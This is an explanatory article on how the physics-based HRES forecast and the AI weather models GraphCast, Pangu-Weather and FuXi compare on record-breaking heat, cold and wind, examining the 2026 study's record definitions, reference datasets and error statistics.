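# How GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi compare with ECMWF's HRES on record-breaking weather

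## The four forecasting systems and the data used to judge them

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Science Advances, 29 April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared HRES, a conventional forecast, with three neural-network forecasts (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) on weather that broke past records for the place and month. HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. In ordinary weather, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature, and all three AI models beat it on wind.

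The comparison bears on whether a weather service can base its warnings on AI forecasts, which cost far less to run. "For high-risk applications, one should not rely solely on AI," Zhang said in *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which led the study with the University of Geneva.

### Forecasting from equations: HRES

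A physics-based forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Observations from weather stations, balloons and satellites have gaps and errors, so a forecasting centre takes its latest short forecast as a first guess and corrects it with the new observations. Meteorologists call this step data assimilation and its result the analysis, a complete map of the atmosphere at one moment.

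The centre then divides the atmosphere into a grid and applies the equations of fluid flow and thermodynamics to the values in each box to calculate the state of the atmosphere a short time later. The computer applies the same equations to the new state, and repeats this until it reaches the end of the forecast. The grid is too coarse to resolve processes smaller than a box, such as those inside clouds. *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedy, parameterization, which uses an approximate function in place of a process that is too complex to compute. These approximations introduce errors, as does the analysis, and small errors at the start grow because the atmosphere is chaotic. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that useful forecasts for the middle latitudes currently extend to about 10 days, and that the atmosphere itself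 limits them to about 15.

HRES, short for "high resolution", is the most detailed forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Meteorologists widely regard it as the best physics-based global forecast. It divides the atmosphere into 137 levels from the ground upward, with grid boxes about 9 km across. ECMWF starts a new run every six hours. The runs that start at 00 and 12 UTC (midnight and noon, Greenwich time) reach ten days ahead, and those that start at 06 and 18 UTC reach 3.75 days. A forecast's lead time is the time between its start and the moment it describes, so a forecast from Monday noon for Wednesday noon has a lead time of two days.

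ECMWF also upgrades HRES, usually once or twice a year. It introduced new versions on 5 June 2018 and 30 June 2020. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 2018 and 2020, so the HRES forecasts for each year come from two slightly different versions.

### Forecasting from past weather: the three AI models

None of the three AI models contains equations of motion. Developers build such a model by training a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, on an archive of past weather. Given the state of the atmosphere at some past moment, the network estimates the state a few hours later. A formula called the loss measures the gap between that estimate and the archived state as a single number. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the loss, and repeats this across decades of archived weather. The network's numbers stay fixed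 after training.

One pass through the network covers only a few hours, so the forecaster reaches further ahead by feeding the output back in as the next input. With six-hour steps, a ten-day forecast takes 40 passes, and errors carry over from each pass to the next. Bi and colleagues found that errors in a seven-day forecast grew far faster with a one-hour step, which requires 168 passes, than with a 24-hour step, which requires 7. They attributed the rapid growth to the lack of physical constraints on the output. Much of the difference between the three models is in how their developers tried to limit this error growth.

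| System | Developer | Grid | Levels | Step | Training years | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | ECMWF | 0.1° (about 9 km) | 137 | equations, short steps | none | none |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | 0.25° (about 28 km) | 37 | 6 hours | 1979–2017 for the 2018 forecasts, 1979–2019 for the 2020 forecasts | squared error |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei Cloud | 0.25° | 13 | 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours | 1979–2017 | absolute error |
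| FuXi | Fudan University | 0.25° | 13 | 6 hours | 1979–2015, with 2016–2017 for validation | absolute error |

GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) is a graph neural network, in which linked points exchange information. Its input is the state of the atmosphere now and six hours earlier, on a grid of just over a million points with 227 weather values at each. The network transfers this information to a coarser mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe. Some links in the mesh join neighbours and others span long distances, so information can cross an ocean in a few exchanges. After 16 rounds of exchange, the network maps the result back to the original grid as a six-hour change and adds it to the current state. A ten-day forecast takes under a minute on one specialised chip, compared with about an hour on a cluster of 11,664 processor cores for HRES.

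Lam and colleagues ended the training by running the network on its own output to limit the build-up of errors, first for two steps and eventually for twelve (three days). The loss was the squared error over all the steps, so a miss of 4°C weighed sixteen times as much as a miss of 1°C. Training on squared error favours smooth forecasts when the outcome is uncertain.

The GraphCast forecasts for 2018 come from a version trained on data through 2017, while those for 2020 come from a version also trained on 2018 and 2019. Because the study defines records relative to 1979–2017, a few of the 2020 "records" may have been matched or exceeded in the later version's training data.

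**Pangu-Weather.** Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023) presented Huawei's model in the Nature paper *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*. It is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. It cuts its input into patches and learns how strongly each patch should draw on the others. Earlier AI weather models had mostly worked on flat maps, whereas Pangu-Weather treats height as a third dimension. It also learns separate adjustments for each latitude and height, because a grid cell near the pole covers much less ground than one at the equator.

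To limit accumulating errors, Huawei designed Pangu-Weather to take fewer steps. The team trained four separate networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and a forecast always uses the longest step that fits. A 56-hour forecast, for example, takes two steps of 24 hours, one of 6 and two of 1. The developers acknowledged that this can make forecasts inconsistent from one lead time to the next. A 24-hour forecast is a single step of one network, while a 36-hour forecast adds two steps of another, so errors can jump between neighbouring lead times for reasons unrelated to the weather. The developers also warned in their Nature paper that AI forecasts are smoother than physics-based ones, which raises the risk of underestimating extremes.

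**FuXi.** The GraphCast team had reported that training a network over more of its own steps improves its long-range forecasts but worsens its short-range ones. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) therefore built FuXi from three versions of one transformer. They trained the transformer to predict six hours ahead from the two latest states, then tuned one version each for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15. The first version runs for 20 steps and passes its last output to the second, which later passes its own to the third. In Chen and colleagues' tests on 2018 data, FuXi and GraphCast performed about equally well up to seven days, and FuXi was better beyond that.

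As the last column of the table shows, GraphCast was trained on squared error, and Pangu-Weather and FuXi on absolute error. This affects a common explanation of why AI models miss extremes. Zhang and colleagues write that developers often train deterministic AI models (those that give one value and no range) on squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the mean of the possible outcomes. Of the three models, this describes only GraphCast, because the forecast that minimises expected absolute error is the median. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since the mean and median both sit well inside the range of possible outcomes. Physics-based models such as HRES are not trained to minimise a particular score, as *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) points out, so a comparison on squared error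 arguably favours a model trained on it.

All three AI models date from 2023, and by late 2026 they had successors. Google was offering GraphCast under the name WeatherNext Graph, and members of the FuXi group had moved on to the system that *FuXi Weather* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) introduced. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026) listed Google's WeatherNext 3 and ECMWF's AIFS as the most prominent AI forecasts.

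### ERA5, the training archive

All three AI models learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF produced it by applying data assimilation to historical observations, using the version of its forecasting system that it was running in 2016 throughout. This gives a consistent, hourly, global record from 1940 onward on a 0.25° grid. The AI models also took their starting states from ERA5, and Zhang and colleagues treated it as the actual weather when scoring them.

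It is still partly produced by a model, and it is more accurate for some variables than for others. Its rainfall values can differ widely from gauge measurements, so the study left out precipitation.

Starting a forecast from ERA5 also gives the AI models a small advantage, because they begin with some information about the period they are forecasting. The ERA5 state for 00 or 12 UTC uses observations from up to nine hours after that time, while the starting state of HRES uses observations from only three hours after. Lam and colleagues avoided the problem by starting GraphCast at 06 and 18 UTC, when ERA5 also uses only three hours of later observations. They found that the starting time changed GraphCast's error by up to 5%. Zhang and colleagues could not do the same because the forecasts they used start only at 00 and 12 UTC. They argue that the mismatch works against HRES and so strengthens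 their result. This seems right for the models started from ERA5.

### The operational variants

No weather service could have issued those forecasts at the time, because the ERA5 data they start from were not yet available. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested operational variants of two of the models, which start from the same real-time analysis as HRES. The Pangu-Weather variant uses the original networks unchanged. For GraphCast, Google DeepMind trained the network further on ECMWF's operational data for 2016–2021 so that it could adapt to the new input. The comparison does not include an operational variant of FuXi.

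The operational variant of GraphCast had extra training on data that covers both test years, including the record-breaking weather it had to forecast. This should have given it an advantage over HRES, but HRES still had smaller errors on records.

### HRES-fc0, the yardstick for HRES

Scoring HRES against ERA5 would also be unfair because HRES starts from a slightly different estimate of the atmosphere, so it would show an error at lead time zero, before it had forecast anything. Lam and colleagues therefore built a separate reference, HRES-fc0, from the initial state of every HRES run, which makes the error at lead time zero equal to zero by construction. For example, if a run starts at 06 UTC and forecasts the temperature at 18 UTC, the reference value is the initial temperature in the 18 UTC run.

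Zhang and colleagues follow what has become standard practice, judging the three AI models against ERA5, and HRES and the operational variants against HRES-fc0. The drawback is that the main comparison uses different references for the AI models and HRES, and these references differ somewhat in air temperature near the ground. Rasp and colleagues found that the choice of reference changes the HRES temperature score even at long lead times, probably because one dataset is systematically warmer or colder than the other. The operational variants are also useful here because they share a reference with HRES.

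### WeatherBench 2, the source of the forecasts

Zhang and colleagues took their forecasts from WeatherBench 2, a public archive that Google set up with researchers from ECMWF. It holds past forecasts from physics-based and AI models, reference data, and code for computing scores. The archive had GraphCast forecasts only for 2018 and 2020, and FuXi forecasts only for 2020, so the main results concern 2020 and the check on 2018 excludes FuXi.

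Rasp and colleagues judged one year of forecasts enough for most scores but cautioned that work on extremes such as heat waves needs more. Zhang and colleagues use 244,450 grid cells, covering all land outside the Antarctic. But one heat wave can break the record in hundreds of neighbouring cells at once, so there are far fewer independent events than cells.

The study also kept the 0.25° grid. The archive's own scorecards average everything to a 1.5° grid, where each cell covers 36 of the smaller ones, and this averaging partly smooths out sharp local peaks. Results for extremes on the two grids are therefore not directly comparable.

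### Measuring the error: RMSE and bias

The study relies mainly on two measures. Root mean square error (RMSE) gives the typical size of the errors. Forecast bias shows whether they lean one way. With *f* for the forecast, *o* for the observed value and *w* for a weight that allows for the smaller area of cells near the poles, the formulas are:

RMSE = √( Σ *w*(*f* − *o*)² / Σ *w* )

Bias = Σ *w*(*f* − *o*) / Σ *w*

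If three equally weighted hot days reach 38, 40 and 42°C and a model forecasts 37, 39 and 40°C, its errors are −1, −1 and −2°C. The squared errors are 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, so the RMSE is the square root of 2, or about 1.4°C. The bias is the average error, about −1.3°C, which means the forecasts were too cold on average.

A second model forecast 39, 41 and 40°C. Its errors are +1, +1 and −2°C, which give the same RMSE of 1.4°C but a bias of zero. RMSE alone therefore doesn't show that the first model was too cold every time while the second erred in both directions.

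The square of the RMSE equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors (their average squared distance from the bias). For the first model this is 1.78 + 0.22 = 2, so nearly all of its squared error comes from its cold bias. For the second model it is 0 + 2 = 2, so all of its squared error comes from variance.

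## What counted as a record

The finding that HRES does better on records depends on which values Zhang and colleagues counted as records.

### The rule

For each grid cell and calendar month, they looked up the most extreme value in ERA5 for 1979–2017, using the values at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. This period matches the training data of nearly all the AI models in the study. They used two variables, the air temperature 2 m above the ground and the wind speed 10 m above it. For heat and wind, the old record is the highest value:

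*r*(*s*, *m*) = max *x*(*s*, *t*), over all times *t* in month *m* of 1979–2017

A later temperature or wind speed *x*(*s*, *t*) in grid cell *s* is a record if it is greater than *r*(*s*, *m*), the old record for that cell and month. The record exceedance is the difference between the two. For cold, the old record is the lowest temperature, and a new record must be below it.

They then checked every value at 00 and 12 UTC in the test year, 2018 or 2020, in the 244,450 cells that are more than half land. They excluded everything south of 60°S because some of the AI models behaved abnormally there.

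The old records stay fixed at their 2017 values. If a cell passes its old August record on three days in 2020, all three days count, even if the first was the hottest. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because nobody retrained the AI models during the test period, so the first record could not improve a model's forecast of the second.

### One grid cell, in August and in January

The paper's example is the cell at 37.5°N, 121°W, in California's Central Valley. ERA5 has 4,836 August temperatures for this cell from 1979 to 2017 (39 Augusts of 31 days, with four values a day), and the highest is the cell's August heat record. August 2020 adds 62 test values, some of which exceeded that record.

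Suppose the old record was 41.0°C, and the cell then reaches 42.3°C at 00 UTC (5 pm in California) on one day and 41.6°C at the same time on the next. Both values are heat records, with exceedances of 1.3°C and 0.6°C. An exceptionally warm night almost never counts as a heat record, because the value at 12 UTC (5 am) would have to beat the hottest August afternoons.

Each month has its own threshold for a record. If the highest January value in the archive is 21°C, then 22°C is a heat record in January, although it would be unremarkable in August. In Siberia, a January heat record can be well below freezing. Such a day is unusual for the place and month, so it is a fair test of whether a model can forecast something new, but it may harm no one. Although dangerous weather motivated the study, its records include mild winter days, and only its breakdown by season partly separates the two.

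### The records of 2020

Under this rule, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, each for one grid cell at one time. Even the heat records were only about one in 1,100 of the values that Zhang and colleagues checked, so they hardly affect a model's average error over the whole year.

The heat records include the Siberian heatwave of early 2020 and the United States heatwave of August 2020. The dataset also contains tens of thousands of less well-known events (Dumé, 2026, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*). The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, which broke some local records by up to 5°C, is excluded because it falls outside the two test years.

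The records occurred in every season and from the tropics to the high latitudes, but there were few or none in South America, Southeast Asia and Australia. This is probably largely because the old records draw on four times of day, while the test values come only from 00 and 12 UTC. Early afternoon in Southeast Asia falls at about 06 UTC, and mid-afternoon in Brazil at about 18 UTC, so test values there have to beat old records from a hotter time of day. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test for 06 and 18 UTC, more records appeared in these regions, and HRES still had smaller errors than the AI models at almost all lead times.

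A rough calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows how many records to expect in a climate that does not change. Fischer (2025), in *How climate change is fuelling record-breaking extreme weather*, explains the principle: after 20 years of measurements, the chance that the latest year is a record is one in 20, because each year is equally likely to be the highest. The same reasoning applies to the values in a grid cell:

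- 244,450 cells × 366 days × 2 times a day gives about 179 million test values in 2020.
- Each test value competes with about 4,700 past values for the same cell and month.
- 179 million ÷ 4,700 gives some 38,000 records of each kind.

| Type of record | Records in 2020 | Ratio to the rough estimate of 38,000 | Records in 2020 with a 31-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 162,751 | 4.3 | 90,471 |
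| Cold | 32,991 | 0.9 | 18,054 |
| Wind | 53,345 | 1.4 | not reported |

The estimate is probably too low, because it treats each value as independent and weather comes in spells. If the temperature held steady for only a day at a time, each day's four values would count as one, so the archive would hold a quarter as many independent values. Each new value would then be about four times as likely to beat them all. The shortfall in cold records is therefore probably larger than the table suggests. The excess of wind records may arise only because storms often last longer than the six hours between values.

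Comparing heat with cold avoids much of this problem, since spells raise both counts. Without warming, the two should be about equal, but 2020 had nearly five heat records for every cold one. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for 2016–2024. All-time daily heat records on land in ERA5 were about 4.1 times as frequent as expected in an unchanging climate, and cold records were about half as frequent. Results for monthly records were broadly similar.

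### A moving window instead of calendar months

Setting records by calendar month makes the threshold somewhat arbitrary. In the northern spring, 30 April is usually warmer than 1 April, yet both days are compared with the same April record. Heat records therefore tend to fall late in the month and cold records early.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether this mattered by giving each day of the year its own threshold, the most extreme value within 15 days on either side. This 31-day window reduced the counts for 2020 to 90,471 heat records and 18,054 cold records. HRES again forecast these records better than the AI models.

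About 76,000 of the window records (roughly 70%) were also monthly records. They made up only about 40% of the monthly temperature records, so the two definitions select rather different sets of days. The check is more informative than the 70% overlap might suggest, because the ranking held on a substantially different sample.

*Pitfalls in diagnosing temperature extremes* (Brunner and Voigt, 2024) describes a bias that likely explains the lower counts. In spring, a 31-day window centred on a given day includes two weeks that are normally warmer. These later days tend to set the threshold, so the middle day rarely exceeds it. The earlier, cooler half of the window does not compensate, because an extreme threshold depends on the warmest values rather than the average. Brunner and Voigt found that, with such a window, a threshold meant to mark the hottest 10% of days in ERA5 marked only 9%,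 and the shortfall exceeded 30% in some regions. The same mechanism works in reverse for cold, and the heat and cold counts in 2020 both fell by about 45%.

### What "outside the training range" means

Zhang and colleagues chose records to test extrapolation, or how a model performs on weather unlike anything in its training data. Extrapolation is easy to define for one variable. If the highest temperature in the training data is 41°C, then 42°C is outside the range. But an AI weather model takes in millions of values at once, and the combination can be new even if each value is within its training range.

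A common definition of extrapolation uses the convex hull of the training data. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around them all. A prediction for a new point is extrapolation if the point lies outside the hull and interpolation otherwise. The same definition works for any number of variables.

But with many variables, almost every new point lies outside the hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested this in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and features from a trained image-recognition network. The hull of the training images contained 90% of the test images when they used 10 features, but only 1% when they used 30. A theorem they cite implies that, for points spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball, the training set would need roughly 11 trillion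 points before a new one would probably fall inside the hull.

GraphCast's input has more than 200 million values, but 39 years of ERA5 at six-hour intervals provide only about 57,000 atmospheric states. Practically every forecast is therefore extrapolation under the hull definition, including the ordinary forecasts on which GraphCast beats HRES, so the definition would not separate records from other weather. Computing the hull would also be impractical.

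Zhang and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, under which at least one variable must lie outside its own range in the training period. Their plot of August temperature against wind speed in the Californian cell illustrates the difference. The highest and lowest past values of each variable form a rectangle around the training data. The hull fits inside this rectangle, so any point outside the rectangle is also outside the hull, but a point outside the hull can still be inside the rectangle. For example, an afternoon could be both very hot and very windy, in a combination that had never occurred in the cell, but the study would not count it unless the temperature or the wind speed broke its own record.

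The test is an imperfect measure of what is new to an AI model. It compares each grid cell only with its own past in the same calendar month, but the model is trained on data from the whole globe and all months. A temperature of 42°C may be unprecedented for one cell in August and still appear thousands of times in the training data for hotter places, or for the same cell in July. The model could in principle apply what it learned from those cases.

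The test's other weakness is that it uses the weather on the day of the record, while the model starts from the weather days earlier. In a five-day forecast of a heat record, the starting temperatures may all be within their usual ranges, so the model may have to produce an unprecedented value without receiving one. Balestriero and colleagues also argue that lying outside the training data is a poor guide to how well a model performs. Showing that a record is outside the training range therefore doesn't prove that this caused the forecast error.

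### Limits of the sample

Neighbouring cells count separately, so a single heatwave can make up a noticeable share of the records. At 60°N, a cell covers about 390 square kilometres. A heatwave that broke records across a million square kilometres at that latitude, once a day for five days, would add about 13,000 heat records, or 8% of the total for 2020. A model that forecast this heatwave badly would do noticeably worse on the whole set.

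Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the double counting and leave a method for separating events to future work. When they kept only the largest exceedance in each cell and month, which reduces repetition over time but not between neighbouring cells, HRES remained ahead at almost all lead times. Their 95% confidence bands probably understate the uncertainty, because the calculation they describe does not group neighbouring cells into events. Similar results in 2018, when the weather was different, are better evidence that a few large events did not decide the outcome.

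The number of records also depends on which dataset is taken as truth. Zhang and colleagues found more records of every kind when they identified them using HRES-fc0 instead of ERA5.

The sample contains no rainfall, so the results do not show which type of model forecasts record rainfall better. Kyle Hilburn of Colorado State University, commenting on the study in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), called extreme rainfall an important area for future research.

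Some of the 2020 records fell within the range of GraphCast's training data, because the version used for that year had also trained on 2018 and 2019. If a cell reached 42.5°C in August 2019, then 42.3°C in August 2020 still counts as a record against 1979–2017, even though the training data included the higher value. In an unchanging climate, this would apply to about one record in 20, and warming probably makes it somewhat more common for heat records. The extra training should have helped GraphCast, so it cannot explain why the model did worse than HRES. The check on 2018 avoids the problem because it used the earlier version.

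## Errors on ordinary weather and on records, by variable and lead time

### All weather in 2020

Zhang and colleagues first compared the models on all the test values for 2020. For temperature, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. For wind speed, all three AI models had a lower RMSE than HRES at nearly every lead time. These results agree with those from the models' developers and from WeatherBench 2.

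### The error on records

Zhang and colleagues calculated a separate RMSE for records. For each lead time τ, they kept only the forecasts whose target was a record:

RMSE(τ) = √( Σ *w*(*s*) [*f*(*s*, *t*, τ) − *o*(*s*, *t*)]² / Σ *w*(*s*) )

This is the general formula, except that both sums run only over the records. Each record is a grid cell *s* at a time *t*, and the forecast *f* comes from the run that started τ before *t*. The weight *w* is proportional to the cosine of the latitude, so a record at 70°N counts about a third as much as one at the equator. The measure leaves out false alarms because it covers only records that occurred.

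The two-day and ten-day errors cover nearly the same events. The events differ only because every forecast had to start within the test year, so a record on 3 January 2020 counts towards the two-day error but not the ten-day error.

The ranking reversed on records, where HRES had a lower RMSE than all three AI models for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days.

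Zhang and colleagues present these errors as curves. The closest source of numerical values is *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), which reports a similar comparison for 2020. It uses a coarser 1.5° grid and takes the old records from 1979–2019, at 00 and 12 UTC only, so its values indicate the rough size of the errors but do not replicate Zhang and colleagues' results. The table shows errors two days ahead, scored as in Zhang and colleagues' study, with HRES against HRES-fc0 and the AI models against ERA5.

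| RMSE at two days, 1.5° grid | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures (°C) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Heat records (°C) | 0.87 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Cold records (°C) | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| All wind speeds (m/s) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Wind records (m/s) | 1.16 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |

**Heat.** The AI models' errors on heat records were 63–70% larger than those of HRES and 37–46% larger than their own errors on temperature in general. HRES did slightly better on heat records than on temperature in general, probably because the general average includes winter nights, when temperatures near the ground are hard to forecast.

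**Cold.** Cold records produced the largest temperature errors for every model. HRES's error was about 30% larger on cold records than in all weather, while the AI models' errors roughly doubled. Among the AI models, FuXi had the smallest error and Pangu-Weather the largest. The sample is small, with 1,084 cold records on this grid compared with 7,754 heat records.

**Wind.** FuXi had the smallest error on wind in general, but its error on wind records was 29% larger than that of HRES. HRES's error was twice as large on wind records as on wind in general, and the AI models' errors were about 2.6 times as large.

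In this table HRES is also slightly better on temperature in general, which seems to contradict the result for all weather. The coarser grid may explain some of this, as may the short lead time, since AI models tend to do relatively better at longer lead times.

### Other years, seasons, regions and hours

The same pattern appeared in 2018 for GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, so it does not depend on one state of the Pacific. In 2018 the Pacific moved from its cool phase (La Niña) to its warm phase (El Niño), and in 2020 it moved the other way. This swing in sea temperatures, the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, strongly influences where temperature records fall, particularly in the tropics.

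HRES also did better in every season and in a wide range of climate zones. In the preprint of the study, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) split the land into the tropics (within 20° of the equator) and the rest of each hemisphere. The evidence is weakest for the southern zone, because South America and Australia had few records and the result there probably depends heavily on southern Africa. A smaller flaw is that the seasonal check uses a single calendar year, so its December–February group combines the end of one northern winter with the start of the next.

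The test at 06 and 18 UTC used lead times of 6 hours, 18 hours and so on. It also removed one difference between the references, because ERA5 at those times of day uses observations from no further ahead than HRES-fc0 does. The AI models still started from ERA5 states that use observations from further ahead. HRES remained more accurate than the AI models, including their operational variants, at almost all lead times. It also remained more accurate when the sample contained only the largest exceedance in each cell and month.

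### Why the lead narrows

A simple calculation suggests why HRES loses much of its advantage at longer lead times. HRES computes one possible course of the weather, whereas training pushes the AI models' forecasts towards the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, given what is known when the forecast starts, the possible temperatures for one day average 36°C with a standard deviation of 3°C, and that the day then reaches 40°C and breaks the record.

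A forecast of the average, 36°C, misses by 4°C. A forecast picked at random from the possible outcomes has an expected squared error of 4² + 3² = 25, or a typical miss of 5°C. The random pick does worse even on a record day because it is as likely to fall below 36°C as above it.

The spread of possible outcomes is small at short lead times and grows at longer ones. The penalty for forecasting a single outcome grows with it, which would reduce HRES's advantage.

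The same calculation shows that smoothness alone cannot explain why HRES had the lower RMSE on records. If HRES were a random draw from the outcomes possible given the same information, the average of those outcomes would have a lower RMSE than HRES on records too. At least one other factor must therefore have contributed. HRES may have had better information about the coming records, or it may have forecast extremes too often. The AI models may have stayed closer to ordinary weather than even the best average would. The reference used to score HRES may also have been easier to match.

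### Two references for the actual weather

In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues chose the records with ERA5 but scored HRES against HRES-fc0. The difference between these two references matters more than usual for records.

At the records chosen with ERA5, HRES-fc0 was slightly less extreme than ERA5 for both heat and cold. Zhang and colleagues suggest this could be a selection effect, since HRES-fc0 was more extreme than ERA5 at the records chosen with HRES-fc0.

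Suppose the old record in a cell is 41.0°C and the true temperature is 40.6°C. If ERA5 is 0.6°C too high, it shows 41.2°C, which counts as a record. HRES-fc0 also has errors, but they need not be upward at the same moment, so on average it would be closer to 40.6°C. The AI models are then scored against 41.2°C, while HRES has an easier target.

This favours HRES, but the later observations in ERA5 favour the AI models. The advantage from later observations is probably much smaller than the gap on records. The starting time changed GraphCast's error by no more than 5%, while the AI models' errors on heat records in the table above are more than 60% larger than those of HRES.

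Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how the choice of reference data affects the scores. They scored every model against ERA5 and then against HRES-fc0, using the same forecasts and the same records, chosen using ERA5, both times. The table gives the range for the three AI models.

| RMSE at two days, 1.5° grid | HRES against ERA5 | AI models against ERA5 | HRES against HRES-fc0 | AI models against HRES-fc0 |
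|---|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures (°C) | 1.60 | 0.98–1.08 | 0.96 | 1.33–1.41 |
| Heat records (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42–1.48 | 0.87 | 1.40–1.49 |
| Cold records (°C) | 2.51 | 1.91–2.26 | 1.25 | 1.69–1.70 |
| All wind speeds (m/s) | 0.65 | 0.57–0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Wind records (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.50–1.60 | 1.16 | 1.43–1.53 |

All three AI models beat HRES on heat and cold records when the reference is ERA5, but HRES beats all three when the reference is HRES-fc0. The same reversal occurs for temperature forecasts in general.

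The two references also differ greatly from each other on heat records. HRES's error was 0.87°C against HRES-fc0 and 2.27°C against ERA5, so the root mean square difference between the references must be at least 1.4°C, which is about as large as the AI models' entire error. Only a third of the ERA5 heat records on this grid were also records in HRES-fc0.

The two datasets disagree partly because their forecasting systems differ. ERA5 uses one model version throughout, with a native grid of about 31 km, while HRES-fc0 comes from newer versions at about 9 km. In 2022, monthly maxima over tropical land were lower in HRES-fc0 than in ERA5. As a result, some continental heatwaves that are clear in ERA5 are weak in HRES-fc0 when measured against ERA5's old records, including the one in India and Pakistan that March. Comparing the two datasets cannot show which is closer to the real temperatures.

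HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records with either reference, whether the records were selected using ERA5 or HRES-fc0. This was also true at five and ten days. HRES led even when scored against ERA5, the dataset used to train the AI models. The wind result is therefore much more secure than the results for heat and cold, although the gap in the first table is smaller for wind.

### The operational variants, scored against one reference

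Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with the operational variants of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather using a single reference, HRES-fc0, both to identify the records and to score every model. All three systems started from the same analysis, so none had the benefit of later observations. HRES again had the lower errors on records.

The records in this test were a very different set, because the values came from HRES-fc0 but the thresholds still came from ERA5.

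| Records in 2020 | Chosen with ERA5 | Chosen with HRES-fc0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 162,751 | 170,136 | 1.0 |
| Cold | 32,991 | 109,155 | 3.3 |
| Wind | 53,345 | 338,235 | 6.3 |

Even if every ERA5 record were also a record in HRES-fc0, at least 70% of the cold records and 84% of the wind records in the second set would not be records in ERA5.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that HRES's finer resolution may be responsible. Its 9 km grid can represent ridges and valleys that ERA5's 31 km grid flattens. Ridges that are higher on the finer grid tend to be colder and windier all year, so HRES-fc0 can break ERA5's cold or wind records there in ordinary weather.

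The maps in the preprint support this explanation. On the map of cold records in HRES-fc0, the top category is 50 to 750 records per cell, out of 732 values tested in the year, compared with 15 to 35 on the ERA5 map. If a cell breaks its cold record hundreds of times in a year, a permanent offset between the datasets is a more likely cause than repeated unprecedented cold.

Averaging over the larger cells of a coarser grid should remove much of the effect of individual ridges. On the 1.5° grid used by Van Velthoven and colleagues, HRES-fc0 had only 1.1 times as many cold records as ERA5 and 1.9 times as many wind records.

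These offsets favor HRES in the test, because it uses the same terrain and equations as the system that produced HRES-fc0 and so reproduces most of them automatically. The Pangu-Weather variant was trained only on ERA5 and could not learn the offsets, so its larger errors are weak evidence about its ability to forecast new extremes.

GraphCast is a better test because its operational variant was fine-tuned on HRES-fc0 for 2016–2021, which includes both test years, and so could learn the offsets. It still had larger errors than HRES. This is the study's best evidence on temperature, since neither unfamiliar data nor a mismatched reference readily explains the larger errors.

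Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested forecasts for 2022, a year that none of their AI models had trained on. They compared HRES with the operational variants of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on the 0.25° grid, again with HRES-fc0 as the reference for all. They used 708 starting times and lead times of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days.

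In ordinary weather, HRES was marginally more accurate for temperature and wind at a lead time of one day. At longer lead times, Aurora had the most accurate temperature forecasts, followed by GraphCast. On observed records, HRES generally had the lowest squared error for heat, cold and wind at all lead times, and Pangu-Weather generally had the highest. Other scores gave different rankings.

Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that HRES-fc0 arguably gives HRES a slight advantage, because it comes from the same forecasting system. Their test resolves the question of training overlap, but it uses the same reference as the 2020 test, so neither test can show whether HRES would keep its lead on temperature records against observations from outside that system.

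### Why the confidence bands are too narrow

Zhang and colleagues drew 95% confidence bands around their error curves. For *n* records, the band extends on either side of the RMSE by about:

1.96 × *σ* / (2 × RMSE × √*n*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the squared errors. With 162,751 heat records, √*n* is about 403, so the band is very narrow. But the formula treats every record as independent. If a model places a heatwave too far east, it will be wrong in hundreds of neighbouring cells for the same reason, and often again twelve hours later.

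A standard correction for correlated errors multiplies the formula's variance for the average squared error by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of records in a group and ρ is the correlation between squared errors within a group. With illustrative values of *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 50.5, and the band should be about seven times as wide. A large heatwave can cover far more than 100 cells.

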